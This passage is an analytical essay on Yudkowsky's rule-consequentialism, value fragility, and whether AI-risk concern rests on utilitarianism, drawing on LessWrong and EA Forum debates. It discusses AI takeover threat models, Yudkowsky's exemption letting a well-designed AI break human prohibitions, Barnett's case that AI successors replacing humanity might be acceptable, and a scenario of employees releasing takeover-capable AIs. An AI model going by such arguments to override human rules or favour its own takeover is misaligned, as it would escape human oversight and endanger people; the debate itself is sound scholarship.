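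With the same invented numbers, if every grab that doesn't help does harm, acting on the feeling produces 570 harmful grabs for every 45 helpful ones. A flat ban then does better unless a helpful grab does about 13 times as much good as a harmful one does harm. This limits the argument, because someone who believed the stakes were high enough could use the same reasoning to break the rule. When one reader asked about cases where vast numbers of lives are at stake, another replied that high stakes make it more important not to trust judgment that may be corrupted. This reply is right if people are especially prone to false alarms when they think they are saving the world, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

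Yudkowsky then considers a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push one innocent person in front of it. He writes a reply for someone whom a philosopher asks what to do. This respondent argues that a human with corrupted hardware can never be as certain of the facts as the story requires. He says it would be right to kill the one in a society of AIs that power could not corrupt, but he refuses to apply this answer to himself.

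Yudkowsky then calls this reply a dodge. He thinks the universe is harsh enough that philosophers may fairly make us consider such cases, and that every legal system involves an implicit choice about how many innocent people to jail to catch the guilty. He answers that he tries to keep the prohibitions humans have made to live in peace with one another, but doesn't think they are right in themselves.

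Yudkowsky therefore exempts a well-designed AI from the rule. He expects a superintelligence to find a better third option. But if it really had only two, and judged that pushing the one person was wiser even after counting the effect on humans who heard about it, he wouldn't take this as a sign that something had gone wrong. Corruption by power is a biological adaptation, he says, and would not appear spontaneously in such an AI's code.

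Readers objected to this exemption in the comments on the original post. Phil Goetz asked whether power corrupts because of human evolution in particular, or because of incentives that would also affect competing AIs. Another reader pointed out that corrupted humans would be writing the programs. Goetz's point is stronger, because a machine with no evolved taste for power may still seize it if doing so serves its goals. Yudkowsky's exemption covers only machines that somebody has managed to design well. By 2026 he was describing AI systems as the product of a process that adjusts hundreds of billions of inscrutable numbers, with results no human chose, a description that excludes every current system from the exemption.

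### Hare's archangel

Yudkowsky calls this "reflective consequentialism", and the label fits because his prohibitions depend on which way a mind tends to err. A deontologist, by contrast, thinks murder is wrong however good the murderer's judgment is. Yudkowsky also imagines minds with the opposite fault, which exaggerate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would need a rule that the ends *don't prohibit* the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

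The post rejects case-by-case calculation as a guide for humans but keeps consequences as the standard for right and wrong. Many utilitarians hold both views. The first commenter mentioned R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, and another reader named his two-level utilitarianism. Hare thought that people should mostly follow firm moral intuitions, and use utilitarian reasoning in calmer moments to decide which intuitions to cultivate. His "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, could reason directly about every case without relying on intuitions, as could Yudkowsky's well-designed AI.

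Hare thinks ordinary people need rules partly because they lack time and information, while Yudkowsky attributes that need almost entirely to evolved self-deception. Goetz complained that Yudkowsky had neglected the unpredictability of consequences, which would be a problem even for an honest mind. Hare also said the archangel should maximize the satisfaction of everyone's preferences, while Yudkowsky leaves open in this post what it should maximize. But Hare could have accepted most of the post and remained a utilitarian, so we can't conclude from it that Yudkowsky isn't one. Only his belief in a plurality of ends could support that conclusion, and even with that belief he could be an objective list utilitarian.

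### Fraud and firebombs

Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that he doesn't steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism. Two EA Forum posts about FTX on 10 November linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, one of them under the title "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable". The essay's argument fits such a case well, because someone who takes other people's money for a good cause also gains wealth and influence, and so has good reason to distrust their own belief that taking it is for the best.

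In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported two attacks in three days in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home*, although an OpenAI spokesperson said the second incident had nothing to do with Altman. Yudkowsky responded with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), in which he calls for an international treaty against building superintelligence. He accepts that states may have to enforce it, as a last resort by an airstrike on an illegal datacenter. He argues that people can predict lawful force of this kind and avoid it by obeying the law, but can't do either with individual violence.

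Yudkowsky's main argument against individual violence is that it would not work. Other researchers would replace anyone who was killed, other companies would buy the chips, and a datacenter abroad would be just as dangerous as one at home. He compares it to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. It doesn't matter whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He adds that violence makes a movement lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

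If violence has no benefit, the high stakes that troubled the 2008 argument don't matter, since even the survival of humanity multiplied by zero is zero. But some readers replied that any delay could be useful, and if the benefit is even tiny, the stakes matter again. The argument then depends on the claim that violence backfires. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. The commenter also warned that the studies were too coarse to show what happens when a mostly peaceful movement has a violent fringe.

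Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) quotes a critic who told Yudkowsky that his only logical reason for avoiding smaller acts of violence was that they are less effective. Mowshowitz says violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that people stress its uselessness because that part isn't obvious. Yudkowsky similarly says in his essay that a moral appeal would leave some people unconvinced, while "it would not work" is an answer to everyone. According to a commenter, when people asked Yudkowsky whether he would approve of terrorism that did work, he denied having said that he would and linked to his 2008 post.

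The linked text gives an answer to the question, but with a different argument. In 2026 Yudkowsky weighed the consequences of an attack and concluded that it would achieve nothing good. In 2008 he told people to keep the rule against murder even when their calculations favor breaking it. Someone who thinks they have found an attack that would succeed can therefore answer the 2026 argument but not the 2008 one. The 2008 argument applies less well to an attack than to fraud, because an attacker who expects to go to prison gains no obvious power or money. It would have to rely on subtler rewards, such as the pleasure of being a hero, or on people's tendency to be overconfident about violence. Unlike Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky does not treat violence as wrong in itself in either argument.

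## Whether worry about AI alignment depends on utilitarianism

Yudkowsky believes in many terminal values but adds up harms across people, so his own morality doesn't tell us whether fear of misaligned AI is utilitarian. It is better to look at the premises of the argument, which are roughly these:

1. Humans have many terminal values.
2. A future optimized for nearly the right values could still be almost worthless.
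3. An advanced AI will not acquire the right values by default.
4. Such an AI could become powerful enough to impose its values on the whole future.

If all four premises are true, a misaligned AI could cause a disaster by the standards of anyone who holds those values. People often leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, since an AI with terrible values and no power can't do much damage. None of the premises refers to total pleasure, and someone who thinks it makes no sense to add up lives can accept all four.

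### One missing value

The second premise is that value is fragile. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it hasn't. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks any of these omissions could leave the future without value, but grants that some others would not.

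Having many values doesn't by itself make value fragile. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources among ten goods, where good *i* gets $r_i$ units. Here are two invented ways to measure the result:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sqrt{r_i} \qquad\qquad M = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{10} r_i\Big)^{1/10}$$

An even split gives *S* = 31.6 and *M* = 10. An AI that leaves out one good and splits everything evenly among the other nine gets *S* = 30, a loss of about 5%, but *M* = 0. Value is fragile only if some goods work like the factors in *M*, so that the rest are worth little without them. Consciousness is plausibly such a good. Boredom is a harder case, because repeating the same blissful hour forever may be a terrible waste but still have some value.

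Hanson commented that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion". He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether good values would become rare only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. This explains why the path looks lucky, but not how far the next minds will depart from those values.

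Other readers thought that boredom would survive because it is useful. One compared spiders and molluscs, which seem to tolerate monotony, with parrots and dogs, which suffer from it. The animals that get bored tend to live longer and face more varied surroundings, so they have to learn. The reader argued that if intelligent machines keep competing and changing one another's environment, only those that keep learning will stay powerful. Another reader said that a machine expanding through the galaxy would need such large experiments that exploring would take a very long time.

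Exploration could last a very long time and still take up only a small part of the future. If it took a billion years out of a hundred trillion, repetition would fill the other 99.999%. The argument from competition is stronger, because rivals can keep creating new problems. But as its author recognized, it fails if one system gets so far ahead that it has no rivals. Competition also preserves only what helps machines win, which might include curiosity but not joy or friendship.

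### How close is close enough?

Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that if you start with an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and mutate it, the value of the resulting future falls rapidly. In an essay on the EA Forum, Carlsmith looks for a general argument for this claim. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

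An AI's goal might match real value fairly well in familiar situations but stop matching it far beyond them, where a powerful optimizer also searches. If the two are completely unrelated there, the fact that an outcome scores highest on the AI's goal is no evidence of its real value. The outcome can then be expected to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the match fails. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific changes. Deleting one item, consciousness, from a list of values would change the resulting world enormously, so the example is little evidence about the effects of small errors in general.

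The argument may also prove too much. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or with life in an experience machine. If slight differences in values are fatal under extreme optimization, these friends would be as bad as a paperclip maximizer by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans with that much power to optimize would produce far better outcomes than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, some differences are survivable, and an AI trained on human writing might fall within the safe range, though nobody has shown where that range ends.

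Hedonists face the same problem. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, where each faction regards the others' hedonium as little better than paperclips. So the argument would still work if premise 1 made only the weaker claim that whatever matters is hard to specify.

### Learning values and caring about them

Yudkowsky expects trouble because niceness takes a lot of work to specify, not because AIs naturally want to be nasty. But language models have since learned a good deal about human values without anyone specifying them. On LessWrong, one reader insisted that the problem was always whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would learn them. Another remembered that when Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, people thought getting an AI to learn human values was part of the problem.

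If the second reader is right, the complexity of value supports less of the case for worrying about AI alignment than it used to. The remaining argument, which Carlsmith quotes from Yudkowsky, is that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI that misjudges a bridge's strength will see the bridge fall, but nothing similar happens to an AI that wants the wrong things. This would be a problem even if human values were simple.

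One reader of *Value is Fragile* doubted that the details of human values need preserving. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts, the reader argued, but anyone who knew that its aim was to win could build a replacement. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue had loved those 8,000 parts for their own sake, it wouldn't have cared what its programmers wanted them for. That reply is right, because people don't love their children as a means of spreading genes, even if that love evolved because it had that effect.

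### Who says that alignment isn't utilitarian

People use the Sequences to distinguish alignment from utilitarianism, but the explicit examples are few and mostly short comments. The clearest is a reply to the LessWrong post *Two reasons for no utilitarianism*, which called utilitarianism the "de facto model of alignment". The commenter disagreed, writing "People talk about utility functions, but that's not the same thing", and linked to *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*.

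In another discussion, a reader listed posts in which Yudkowsky argues against giving an AI one great moral principle. Someone replied that utilitarianism is already complex in the relevant sense, so his argument doesn't apply to it. That is a fair reply for utilitarians who admit that wellbeing is hard to define, but it doesn't defend those who would give an AI only the word "happiness" as its goal.

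Someone on the EA Forum worried that doing the most good might mean turning the whole universe, including humanity, into hedonium. A commenter pointed to LessWrong's page on the complexity of value and said they had faced the same dilemma years before, until they asked, "Is it ok if we don't turn my mom into hedonium?"

Some critics link concern about AI risk to utilitarianism. In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published a paper that placed rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism in one "bundle" of ideologies behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, associates effective altruism with impartial, utilitarian calculation. It complains that effective altruism focuses on imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers at the expense of immediate harms that are harder to quantify.

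This is a reasonable complaint about arguments that multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future lives. But it doesn't apply to someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing the people alive today. Even if utilitarians made the worry popular, it doesn't follow that everyone who shares it has to be a utilitarian.

### Would AI successors be so bad?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, thinks the usual case for delaying AI isn't utilitarian enough. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he asks why a total utilitarian who counts the welfare of every conscious being should care whether AIs share human preferences. In a later post, he says that an asteroid that killed everyone could end civilization for good, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might build their own civilization, full of beings with good lives. On the total utilitarian view, then,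 human extinction wouldn't necessarily prevent a valuable future.

Barnett concludes that the usual case relies on an unstated preference for the human species. He grants that utilitarians could defend delay by arguing that AIs won't be conscious, or that misaligned AIs would create great suffering, but he complains that they rarely present evidence for such claims.

One commenter said it was a strong claim that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one, and that Barnett couldn't shift the burden of proof by accusing others of speciesism. Barnett replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions, so people should suspend judgment. Another reply came close to Yudkowsky's argument: humans care about many things, AIs probably won't care about the same ones, and a universe under their control will therefore be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards those were,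 since humans disagree with one another, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how parochial the argument sounds.

The commenters said that the next generation of humans will have far more of our values than an arbitrary AI would, because of shared genes and culture. Barnett answered that real AIs won't be arbitrary, because people will train them on human data. This is his best point, and it turns the dispute into an empirical one about how much of what we care about survives training.

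But Barnett pays too little attention to views between utilitarianism and loyalty to a species. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't understand. He wants them to be conscious, enjoy their lives, and keep learning and choosing freely, but he doesn't require them to be human. Someone with this view can oppose an AI takeover without caring about human DNA, provided they have reason to think the AIs would lack these qualities.

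A total utilitarian can also reply to Barnett. One critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that altruists can get much of what they want even if not everyone is an altruist. If 10% of people want to use vast amounts of computation to do good and the other 90% care about status, the 10% might buy the computation. Another critic asked why unaligned AIs with unknown values should serve utilitarian ends better than humans, some of whom are known to be utilitarians.

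### People alive now

Carlsmith distinguishes the fear that AIs will kill everyone from the fear that they will steer civilization toward a future of almost no value. People often conflate the two. He imagines law-abiding humans who spend their own money on making paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, even if they thought the hobby was pointless. But ordinary morality already condemns an AI that murders people for their atoms, so objecting to it doesn't require a theory of what makes galaxies valuable.

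As Torres notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), people disagree about why human extinction would be bad. They can still agree that they don't want to die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September. It followed a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, that drew attention to experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. The public asked why companies were racing to build something their own staff thought might destroy everyone, a question a parent can ask without having any view about total wellbeing.

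Concern for people alive now doesn't automatically favor delay, though. Barnett assumed that a ten-year pause would reduce extinction risk from 2% to 1%, and that about 68 million people would die each year of the pause whom AI-driven medicine could have saved. That comes to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, in exchange for a one-point reduction in everyone's risk. With that many deaths, a pause saves more living people than it loses only if each year of it cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.83 percentage points. The commenter he was answering expected a reduction of notably more than one point a year, but admitted that this was controversial. Barnett also made the case for AI look stronger by assuming that it would prevent all of those deaths from the first day.

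The threshold is far lower if future people count equally and their lives add up. If extinction would prevent a trillion future people from existing, a pause need only cut the risk by 0.007 points a year to be worth having. This result depends almost entirely on those two assumptions. Someone who rejects them can still care about the future, as most grandparents do, but can't use this calculation to justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A utilitarian who uses it also has to answer Barnett's question about whether AI successors would count among the trillion.

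### Utilitarians as the danger

In September 2026, *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argued that total utilitarians inside AI companies threaten human survival. An EA Forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, names the essay's author as Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

Hendrycks starts from much the same premise as Barnett. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a total utilitarian should want the resources to go to AIs, even if that left none for us. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he worries about would endorse human extinction, but he fears they would accept a risk of it. In one of his scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in charge,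 but utilitarian employees release AIs capable of taking over because they think human control would prevent too much future wellbeing.

Carlsmith compares utilitarians to the paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky's best-known example. The machine would fill the universe with one optimal pattern, and in theory so would a total utilitarian, who would turn our atoms into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) instead of paperclips. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky doesn't think human values are utilitarian, but that his talk of filling the galaxies with "Fun" can sound like a similar goal. On Carlsmith's account, decent people differ from such maximizers because they give some weight to what others want, even others with very different values.

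A utilitarian still has good reason to want AI alignment. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever arbitrary goals it had rather than maximize anyone's wellbeing, human or artificial. Somebody objected that it might happen to pursue its own wellbeing very effectively. It might, but relying on that would be unwise for anyone who cares how the future turns out. The conflict comes later, when people know how to align an AI and have to decide whether to align it with humanity or with the greatest total happiness.

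As a remedy, *Suicidal Compassion* proposes Eigenism, the theory that you should care about others in proportion to how closely you are connected with them. The theory comes from Hendrycks' own *Eigenism* (2026), posted four months earlier, though the essay doesn't present it as his invention. Giving up impartiality creates its own problems. According to a hostile review, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the theory makes you matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger.

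There is little evidence about what people in AI companies believe. *Suicidal Compassion* asserts that a large fraction of those involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, but it cites no survey. It relies partly on personal ties between Anthropic's staff and the founders of effective altruism, including a shared house and two marriages, one of which has ended. These ties don't show which of them, if any, would trade humanity for hedonium.

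Its figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks treats the 10% as utilitarians, although someone can think AIs will be better than us without believing that only wellbeing counts. Earlier, in 2024, Critch estimated that more than 1% of developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, accept extinction for one reason or another, including anger at humanity and love for their chatbots. This was his impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

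Surveys of AI researchers tend to cover their worries rather than their moral theories. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that existential risk was not among researchers' main concerns, which included misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Whether a researcher fears misinformation or extinction doesn't show whether they are a utilitarian.
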